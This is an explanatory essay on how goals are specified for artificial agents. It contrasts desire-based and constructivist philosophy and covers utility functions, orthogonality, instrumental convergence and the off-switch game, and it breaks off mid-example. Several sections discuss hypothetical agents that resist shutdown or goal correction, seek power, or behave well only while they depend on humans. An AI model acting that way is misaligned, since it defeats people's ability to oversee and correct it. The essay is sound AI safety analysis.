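# Specifying goals for artificial agents: desire-based and constructivist approaches

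## What it means to give an artificial agent a goal

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to bring something about. Examples range from a simple chess program to a language model that writes software for hours with nobody approving each step. Whoever builds such an agent has to decide what it should try to bring about, and on what basis. Philosophers have argued for centuries over similar questions about people, including where a person's goals come from and whether reasoning can ever show that some of them are mistaken.

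Their answers suggest two ways of setting a machine's goals. Desire-based specification takes some desires as given, either the agent's own or those of the people it serves, and uses reason only to find the means and keep the desires consistent. Constructivist specification accepts a goal only if it comes through a suitable procedure of reasoning, such as a test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, or an agreement that everyone affected could accept. The two approaches overlap, which affects how to compare them.

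### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the practical worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before most of the technology existed. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually have, and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

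In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns to fight from war games may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules for winning differ from what the country wants. The machine has to learn from games because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

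In these stories, the machine or the charm works correctly and achieves the stated goal, but that goal differs from the one somebody had in mind. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, call this the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a machine's objectives in a way that anticipates everything that could go wrong. The difficulty grows with the range of situations in which the machine acts alone, and they think it is worst for a general intelligence meant to help with most of what people do.

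Wiener used the checkers programs of his day to explain why it is not enough to watch a machine and step in. The simplest programs gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also stopped periodically to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights, and could not predict how the program would play. Checkers is also an easier case than a factory, which has no rules that settle what counts as success. In checkers, the rules define winning, so even a surprising strategy serves the purpose.

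### Goals, desires and reasons

The bottle factory illustrates the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means to another goal. The owner wanted bottles in order to make money, and presumably wanted the money for something else. Making bottles was the machine's final goal. When the bottles stopped selling, the owner had no use for them, but the machine's goal had not changed. Many specification errors plausibly happen this way, when people give an agent one of their own instrumental goals as its final goal.

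Engineers have several ways of writing a goal down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* groups them under a "standard model". A planning program in a predictable environment receives a cost function and a description of the goal state, and finds the cheapest sequence of actions that gets there. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and a discount factor γ, usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then learns a way of acting that maximises the expected value of

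r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

A utility function is a more general way to specify a goal. It gives every possible outcome a number, so that outcome A gets a higher number than B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Under uncertainty, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This works only if the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But the consistency rules don't restrict what A, B and C are, and *AGI safety from first principles* cautions that practically any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a machine that sits still forever maximises a function that ranks sitting still above everything else. We can therefore predict almost nothing about what an agent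 will do just from knowing that it has a utility function.

Giving an artificial agent a goal requires knowing what steers it, which is what "desire" refers to here. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain a contrast that philosophers draw between two kinds of mental state. If you believe something and the world turns out otherwise, you are under pressure to change the belief. If you intend to go shopping on Wednesday and find that you have not yet gone, you go shopping rather than drop the intention. Their example is an intention, but a desire also moves an agent to make the world a certain way. For a machine, "desire" means whatever plays this role in choosing its actions, without implying that the machine feels anything.

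The explanation for why an agent pursues a goal may not be a normative reason to pursue it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a sugar tax that would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt chancellor might introduce the same tax because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That explains her action but gives her, as chancellor, no normative reason for it. Similarly, a machine's training may fully explain why it pursues a goal without settling whether there is any normative reason to pursue it.

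Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a normative reason. On desire-based accounts, a fact is a reason for you to act when it helps explain how the action would get you something you desire. For example, if Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go. On value-based accounts, the action has to serve something valuable, and desiring that thing is not enough.

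Human welfare, finally, is how well people's lives go for them, and theories differ on whether this consists of satisfied desires, pleasure or a list of goods. Sparks and Wright imagine Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money, neglects everyone around him, and is fully consistent in preferring this life. If welfare is satisfied desire, a machine that makes him richer benefits him, but if it is a list of goods that includes friendship, the machine is helping him make his life worse.

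People also cannot simply report what would make them happy. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, points out that riches may bring anxiety and envy, and a long life may be a long misery. He says you would have to be omniscient to know for certain what would make you happy. This eighteenth-century problem about planning one's own life is close to the specification problem. A designer who decides to "just program in welfare" still has to solve it.

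### Hume and Kant on what reason can do

David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave the two classic answers to whether reason can judge goals. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and without those wants the sum would not lead him to do anything. Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions", where "passions" covers both desires and emotions.

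Hume's argument for the slogan is that only something that represents the world can be false, and a passion doesn't represent anything. He allows us to call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases the fault is in the judgment. He concludes that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no mistake of reasoning.

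Hume counted benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature, and thought that people mistake such calm desires for reason. He did not recommend indifference to the world, but in his view our makeup keeps us from it, and no argument could make a creature without those instincts care. The orthogonality thesis extends this idea to machines. It claims that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be.

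Kant agrees with Hume about much of everyday reasoning. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. Kant calls such rules hypothetical imperatives. They bind you only while you have the purpose they serve.

Kant thinks morality would have to bind people regardless of what they want, and a rule that does so is a categorical imperative. It applies to maxims, the principles people act on. A full statement of a maxim gives the action, the circumstances and the purpose. The test is whether you could will that everyone act on your maxim as a universal law. Another version of the imperative forbids treating any person merely as a means, and Kant calls this principle "the supreme limiting condition" of all our ends.

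For Kant, reason mainly limits a person's goals. Most goals, such as a career or hobby, still start as desires, and reason rules out some of them and some ways of pursuing the rest. It also adds a few, since he thinks each of us must to some extent make other people's ends our own.

The dispute affects what we should expect a very capable machine to do as it learns more. If Hume is right, better knowledge improves its choice of means but does not change its final goals. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) considers the alternative, that a superintelligence might discover correct values, or even a cosmic purpose, and freely drop its earlier inclinations. Such a machine would not necessarily be friendly to us, because correct values, if there are any, might rank human beings much lower than we rank ourselves.

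### Constructivism and its three forms

Constructivists take up Kant's idea that reason does more than find means to ends, though not all of them accept his conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that truths about what we ought to do, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The political philosopher John Rawls introduced the term to moral theory in lectures he gave in 1980. In *Constructivism in ethics*, O'Neill (1998) describes the aim as building substantial principles from minimal and uncontroversial materials, such as "a slender account of action and reason".

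Moral realists think good moral reasoning detects facts that already exist, as a thermometer measures temperature. Constructivists think idealised reasoning determines the moral facts, much as votes determine who wins an election. In the words of the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". Constructivism is attractive to a designer because it requires a procedure and grounds for trusting it, rather than a finished list of moral facts.

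Constructivists disagree about how much the procedure can establish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* frames the issue as whether people with wildly different values would reach the same principles if they all reasoned correctly. Kantian constructivists say they would, because the procedure gives every rational agent the same basic moral principles whatever it desires. Humean constructivists say the procedure only makes an agent's existing values coherent, so different starting values can lead to different results.

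The standard example is an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people above all else and whose attitudes are perfectly coherent. Sharon Street, the best-known Humean constructivist, accepts that this Caligula may have no reason to stop. Korsgaard holds that correct reasoning would lead even him to the ordinary duties to keep promises, give help and do no harm. Critics suspect that she reaches this conclusion only by tacitly assuming a realist premise about the value of humanity. They object that Street's theory gives no grounds for saying Caligula is wrong. A similar problem could arise in a machine. If training leaves an agent with strange values, a procedure that only makes those values coherent will not correct them.

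Contractualism says that right principles are those people could agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon gave it its best-known forms. It is narrower in scope, covering justice, or right and wrong, without trying to construct every reason anyone has. Scanlon, for instance, assumes that we have reason to live with others on terms they could not reasonably reject. O'Neill, herself a Kantian, sees a further difference in that Kantian constructivists claim unconditional authority for their results and contractualists do not.

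Humean constructivism is both desire-based and constructivist, because it starts from whatever the agent happens to value but treats a goal as correct only if it survives the procedure. The consistency rules behind a utility function resemble a minimal form of it, since they too rule out certain combinations of preferences and accept whatever is left. A sharper distinction is between procedures that can reject a desire that fits perfectly well with all the agent's others, such as Kantian and contractualist ones, and procedures that can't, such as Humean ones.

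### Whose desires, and who does the constructing

Two further questions arise here, and people often confuse them. One is whose desires count. Hume was writing about agents who act on their own desires, but an engineer can build a machine to act on someone else's. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook passage that Sparks and Wright quote, reject machines that pursue "their objectives" and ask for machines that pursue "our objectives" while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine, called an assistance agent, is still desire-based because its reason serves ends that it takes as given, but those ends are now ours. It does need one desire of its own, in the thin sense above, to move it to help. An argument that machines with arbitrary desires are dangerous does not by itself apply to the assistance agent, but Ebenezer is a problem even for one that is perfectly helpful.

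The other question is who carries out the construction. Designers can do it beforehand, for example by working out which principles nobody could reasonably reject and training a machine to follow them. The machine then has those principles as it might have any others, and need not be able to reconstruct the argument for them. Alternatively, the agent can carry out the procedure itself, case by case, as it reasons. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, lean toward this second approach. They want machines that assess for themselves which ends are good, though they stop short of asking for Kant's kind of autonomy.

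People can read and debate a finished list of principles, but the list brings back the specification problem because it is only as good as its writers' foresight. An agent that constructs principles as it goes can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it may also reach unexpected conclusions faster than people can follow.

### Four tests of "safer"

Whether one approach is safer than another depends on what "safer" means. There are at least four tests of safety, and Wiener's article touches on each.

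1. Is human welfare protected when the agent succeeds? Suppose it achieves exactly the goal it has. Wiener's war machine fails this test, because its victory on points is the disaster.
2. How bad is the result when the specification is slightly wrong? This is the "colorful imitation" again. A factory with a production target ten per cent too high leaves its owner with some spare bottles. A factory told to maximise production has no point at which to stop.
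3. Does the agent stay open to correction? In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. Wiener adds that an off switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because no signal tells him where his limbs are. The people in charge likewise need to learn in time that something is wrong, and the agent must not get in their way.
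4. Can anyone check that the goal was taken up? Designers may intend one goal and produce an agent with another. Wiener expected automation to rob them of any effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Watching it behave well settles less than one would hope, since the same good behaviour fits many different goals.

An approach can do well on one of these and badly on another. An agent that accepts every correction is only as safe as the person correcting it. An agent firmly committed to a principle that protects people will resist a malicious operator, but if the principle is slightly wrong, it may also resist a well-meaning one. Wiener saw a version of this conflict in slavery, where owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient. He thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

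## Starting from the agent's own desires, and how human welfare can drop out

A designer who uses the desire-based approach specifies how strongly the agent should want each possible outcome and leaves the rest to the agent's reasoning. Engineers have a standard procedure for this, which works equally well whether or not any of the desires concern people.

### From a list of outcomes to a utility function

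Suppose a courier company wants a program to choose routes for its vans. The designers first list the possible outcomes of a choice. A toy list has three: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or never arrives. They then rank the outcomes in that order, from best to worst.

The ranking is enough to choose a route only if the program can predict each route's outcome with certainty. Usually it has to compare gambles, such as an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of never arriving. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, there is a utility function whose probability-weighted averages rank the gambles in the same order as the agent does.

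1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Continuity lets us assign numbers to the outcomes. We give the best outcome, on-time delivery, a utility of 1 and the worst, loss, a utility of 0. We then find the gamble between these two that the agent considers exactly as good as a certain late delivery. If that gamble has a 70% chance of on-time delivery, late delivery has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the zero on a thermometer.

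To evaluate an action a, the program multiplies the utility of each outcome o by its probability if the program does a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The program then takes the action with the highest total. Say the fast route has an 80% chance of on-time delivery and a 20% chance of loss, for a total of 0.8. The slow route has a 10% chance of on-time delivery and a 90% chance of lateness, for a total of 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. The program takes the fast route. If late delivery had a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the slow route would total 0.91 and the program would take it.

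A popular argument for the axioms is that others can exploit an agent that violates them. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until its money runs out. Some people conclude that training will eliminate such losses, so any heavily optimised agent will maximise expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts this and treats expected utility as a substantive assumption about what makes an agent good at choosing means to an end.

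Many real systems have no stored utility function. The forum post *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* distinguishes the goals an agent represents internally and plans with from the goals an observer could infer from its behavior. A designer can write down the internal kind, but in a neural network, training produces whatever plays the role of desires, and a utility function at best describes the result.

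Human welfare can drop out at the first step. On the courier's list, "the parcel arrives on time" covers both a delivery that harmed nobody and one in which the van hit a cyclist. The program treats these as the same outcome, so it cannot prefer one to the other, yet it still satisfies all four axioms. The designers can split the outcome in two, but then they have to decide how much worse the accident makes it, and the axioms don't help with either step.

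### Williams on what an agent has reason to do

On Bernard Williams's account, the courier program has no reason, independent of its list, to avoid cyclists. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams argues that you have a reason to do something only if it connects with what already motivates you, which he calls your "subjective motivational set", or S. The set contains desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction, and Williams stresses that none of these has to be selfish.

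The view is more demanding than "you have reason to do whatever you feel like". Suppose you want a gin and tonic and believe the bottle in front of you contains gin, but it contains petrol. You have no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although you think you do. Deliberation can also do more than find means to what you want. It can fit several wants into one afternoon, weigh those that conflict, or work out what would count as an entertaining evening. Sometimes you imagine an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it, so deliberation can change S itself.

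Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist. His family mean that he has an external reason, one that holds regardless of what he wants.

Williams replies that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it. An external reason cannot do that alone, since it is supposed to hold even while Owen is unmoved. Owen would have to come to believe in it and be moved as a result, through correct deliberation rather than his family's rhetoric. But deliberation has to start from a motive he already has. If one of his motives leads to enlisting, the reason was already internal, and if none does, he has no starting point for deliberating his way to enlisting. Williams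 concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, and that their suggestion of irrationality is "bluff".

On this account, we may still call a person cruel or selfish, or the courier program dangerous, but telling the program about the danger gives it no reason to change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant's view that knowing an action is right is enough by itself to provide a reason to do it. A later section discusses whether Kant's view could hold for a machine.

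Williams's agent is less rigid than the courier program. Williams thinks there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so an agent that deliberates as he describes might gain or lose desires in ways its designers never planned. A program with a fixed utility function can't do this, and neither kind of agent is guaranteed to care about people.

### The argument, premise by premise

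Combined with some claims about capable machines, this view of reasons leads to a worrying conclusion:

1. Rationality does not criticise final desires. It finds means to them and keeps them consistent.
2. A highly capable agent can have almost any final desires.
3. Almost any final desire is easier to satisfy if the agent has more resources and keeps running.
4. People use resources that the agent could use, and they can switch it off.
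5. So the agent will reliably spare people only if their welfare is among its final desires, with enough weight to beat what it could gain by harming them.

Hume and Williams supply the claim about rationality. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a capable agent can want almost anything. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and use all of its skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

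Bostrom says that his thesis can draw support from Hume but does not depend on him. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and some moral beliefs motivate on their own. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or it might be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires as we know them.

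Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. The argument therefore works with a weaker premise than the one it opens with. Some final desires may well be irrational, so long as a machine can have them and still be very capable.

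*General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper on a discussion forum, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. It defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. In a machine that maximises utility, the utility function is separate from the part that calculates, so a designer can swap one utility function for another. For other designs, the paper puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies the claim. They have to name a goal that nobody could ever build an efficient agent to pursue, not even a whole society that badly wanted to and had a million years to try. This is a strong argument that such agents are possible, but it doesn't establish how likely we are to build one.

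The premise about resources and survival comes from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants digits of pi will compute more of them if it keeps running and keeps wanting them, so it has a reason to resist being switched off or having its goal corrected.

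Modest goals may not avoid this problem. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom points out that if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

The conclusion includes the word "reliably" because an agent may treat people well only while doing so serves its desires. A pi-calculating machine has good instrumental reasons to cooperate with people while it depends on them for electricity and repairs. If it later expects to compute more digits by getting rid of us, it no longer has those reasons, even though its desires have not changed. Its good behaviour while it depends on us is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

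### What a weight on harm can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to include harm to people in the utility function. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the size of the weight matters. Let the agent maximise

U = output − w × harm

where w is the weight it gives to harm. Plan A produces 100 units of output and 30 units of harm. Plan B produces 95 units of output and no harm. Plan A scores 100 − 30w and plan B scores 95, so the agent chooses B only if w is greater than 5/30, or 1/6.

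Suppose the designers set w at 1. Plan A then scores 70, the agent picks the harmless plan, and everyone is satisfied. Later a new technology makes the harmful plan far more productive but no more harmful.

| Output of plan A | Weight needed for the agent to choose plan B |
|---|---|
| 100 | more than 1/6 |
| 1,000 | more than about 30 |
| 10,000 | more than about 330 |

With w still at 1 and an output of 1,000, plan A scores 970 and the alternative scores 95. The agent cares about harm exactly as much as it did when it passed every test, but the weight that protected people at low stakes is now too small to do so. The earlier tests had shown only that w was greater than 1/6.

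Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names both sides of this problem, though he is sceptical that it will arise on a catastrophic scale. "Catastrophic underweighting" means giving far too little negative value to the disempowerment of humanity. "Rapid swamping" means valuing some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh that disempowerment. In the illustration, both reduce to the same inequality, because the outcome depends only on how w compares with the extra output per unit of harm.

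Raising the weight creates another problem. At w = 31 the agent makes the right choice in the table's second row, but it also rejects a plan with an output of 100 and a harm of 4 in favour of doing nothing, because 100 − 124 is less than zero. People often accept small harms for large benefits, as when they get vaccinated despite the sore arm that follows. An agent with a very large weight on harm would refuse to help them do so.

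Designers could instead cap the output that counts toward utility. With a cap of 100, plan A never scores more than 100 − 30w, so a weight just over 1/6 is enough however much plan A produces. A cap also helps with the paperclip counter, since even a modest weight on harm gives it a reason to stop checking once the checks start to hurt someone. However, the weight needed depends on how much the harmless alternative produces. If plan B produced only 10 units, the weight would have to exceed 3.

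A utility function of this standard kind cannot express an absolute ban, under which no amount of output could justify any risk of the harm. Suppose the agent prefers 1,000 harmless units of output to 95, and prefers 95 to the outcome with the harm. Continuity then requires the agent to prefer some gamble, with a small chance of the harm and otherwise 1,000 harmless units, to a certain 95. Kantian and contractualist approaches instead offer rules that remove a plan from consideration before any comparison starts.

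### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that arguments of this family use "intelligence" in two senses. The argument they criticize has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". But a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level, to escape our control, whereas orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

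Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It would be dangerous only if it could look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. It would also have to remain unable to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why its insights should stop there.

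The argument above does not assume that a machine cannot think about its goals, so this objection works only against people who do assume that. "I cannot win if I am turned off" is a prediction, and it matters to any plan for winning. But the thought that some things are more important than winning changes what an agent does only if something in the agent responds to it. If Williams is right, an agent that surveys its goals has to judge them by what is already in its S, and an S that contains only the desire to win at Go gives it little basis for questioning that desire.

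So where the insights stop is not arbitrary, though it depends on a disputed view about reasons. Müller and Cannon anticipate a similar reply, that no goal is better than any other, and complain that the people who rely on it neither say so nor defend it. They also ask whether an agent could see what is right but lack the motivation to do it, and whether such an agent would be dangerous. Their objection establishes that the argument needs an account of this kind to explain why reflection would not help, and that the word "intelligence" does not provide one.

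Two of their own remarks make this less reassuring. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They also think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by them, perhaps without harming anyone. An agent that reflects on its goals might therefore start caring about our survival, but it might also stop.

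Language models already produce the kind of thought that the imaginary Go program lacks. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, because the point was to save lives without creating needless harm. That counts against the old picture of a machine too literal-minded to grasp what people meant. It is weaker evidence about motivation, since the model had nothing to lose by refusing in a conversation.

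### Would arbitrary desires favour taking power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow offers a different line of criticism. He accepts that a capable agent could want anything and asks what it would then do. He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

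Thorstad adds that even if many agents pursue some power, it does not follow that they pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good reply to the claim that the usefulness of power alone leads to catastrophe. It also confirms the argument's conclusion, since he holds back because he cares enough about other people's welfare.

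Gallow then tests the convergence thesis mathematically. He grants that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how much the agent desires it. These numbers are drawn independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one act is seizing power and the other is dancing.

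With more options or several stages, three biases appear:

- If the desires follow a bell curve, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages over many outcomes, which pulls its score towards the middle, so it is less often the best option and also less often the worst.
- The agent leans towards acts that give it more choices later. Imagine ten prizes, one offered each day, where taking a prize ends the game. If the agent's desires for all ten come from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.
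- In many decisions the agent leans towards keeping its present desires, because its later choices will then suit what it wants now.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent gets another choice after each round of Russian roulette it survives, while the safe option ends the game. An agent with random desires may then be more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion may be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely.

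Tarsney partly restores the thesis by defining power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, and almost certain to if it extends the range in every direction. But most real choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose.

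His proof uses a case like this one. An agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other nine. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because the second would leave a 1/12 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about how its desires arose.

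The uncertainty shrinks as the power on offer becomes nearly total. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty can get nearly whatever it wants, so Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to be tempted by such power unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many rivals with comparable power.

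Thorstad doubts that counting possible desires is the right method. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does better to keep its options open than to let someone shut it down, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would now go to Dreamland and stay there. Objecting that any sensible agent would see those states as much alike gives up the counting, and with it the reason for expecting agents to resist shutdown.

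He makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street and is horrified at the thought of robbing her, and those values could not easily have been reversed. An agent's desires depend on how it came by them, so adding blackmail and murder to the list of options does not make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

These replies weaken the claim that disaster is the default. They do less to weaken the conclusion that people are safe only if the agent cares enough about them. The weighting example involves only a production target and a weight that somebody set too low, with no random desires or bid for power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, likewise describe the worry as one about side effects, which may be quite harmful even when the goals are harmless. Gallow largely confirms one item on Bostrom's list, keeping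 one's desires, and this tendency would make a mistaken weight hard to correct. He notes that such an agent may not let us shut it down to change what it wants.

### Shared reasons and sympathy

Perhaps an agent's desires can give it reason to protect people even if it has no special concern for them. In his book *Slaves of the Passions*, the philosopher Mark Schroeder tries to show that desires can give everyone the same reasons, including moral ones. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls it the most complete book-length defence of a Humean, desire-based view of reasons.

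One way to derive shared reasons from agents' own desires would be to find a desire that every agent must have. McPherson, in *Hypotheticalism*, calls this approach "quasi-Kantian" and explains that Schroeder rejects it. Schroeder instead relaxes what it takes for an action to serve a desire, so that every possible agent has some desire or other that the action serves. For example, one person may want company, another customers and a third to win an argument. If telling the truth makes each of these slightly more likely, all three have a reason to be honest, though they have no desire in common.

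Such a weak reason would not restrain anyone for long. Schroeder therefore adds an account of weight, meant to show that shared reasons can weigh heavily regardless of what anyone wants. Evers argues in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* that the attempt fails and that we should reject the Humean approach to reasons altogether. McPherson also concludes that the account of shared reasons cannot work.

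Even if Schroeder is right, a designer gains little. If a very loose connection between an action and a desire is enough for a reason, a pi-calculating machine has some reason to help the engineer who keeps it running, but also some reason to divert the electricity from her house. Which reason is stronger depends, again, on their weights. The weights in Schroeder's theory measure how strongly considerations count in favour of an action, whereas the machine acts on the numbers in its utility function, so someone would have to make the two agree.

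Hume himself relied on sympathy, which is much more ordinary. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* he describes it as a process by which feelings pass from one person to another. When I see the signs of your distress in your face and voice, I form an idea of what you feel, and the idea becomes so lively that it turns into a feeling of my own. He compares people to strings tuned alike, where the movement of one sets off the rest. We sympathize more with people who are close to us or like us, and Hume thinks we correct for this in our moral judgments by taking a more general point of view.

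An agent built on Hume's full picture of human nature could therefore be very considerate. But sympathy as he describes it is a feature of human minds, and much of its strength comes from our resemblance to one another. A machine would lack it unless somebody built it in or training happened to produce it. *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* suggests that an artificial version might be a system that perceives the desires of others and adopts them as its own, perhaps only temporarily. Since people want incompatible things, the system would also need a way to reconcile their desires.

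## Making the agent serve what people want

An agent can take on other people's desires without having anything like sympathy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building assistance agents, whose only task is to learn what people want and help them get it. He argues that because such an agent stays uncertain about people's wishes, it will always have some incentive to ask for guidance before it acts and to let people switch it off.

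If this works, it removes two of the dangers of an agent with its own desires. The agent has no production target to balance against people's wishes, so nobody has to choose a weight for harm. And a wrong first guess about those wishes need not last, because the agent has a reason to find the mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests the argument on a very simple case. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which gives a payoff of zero. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's payoff is always the same as the human's.

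Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Deferring to a human who chooses wrongly 20% of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

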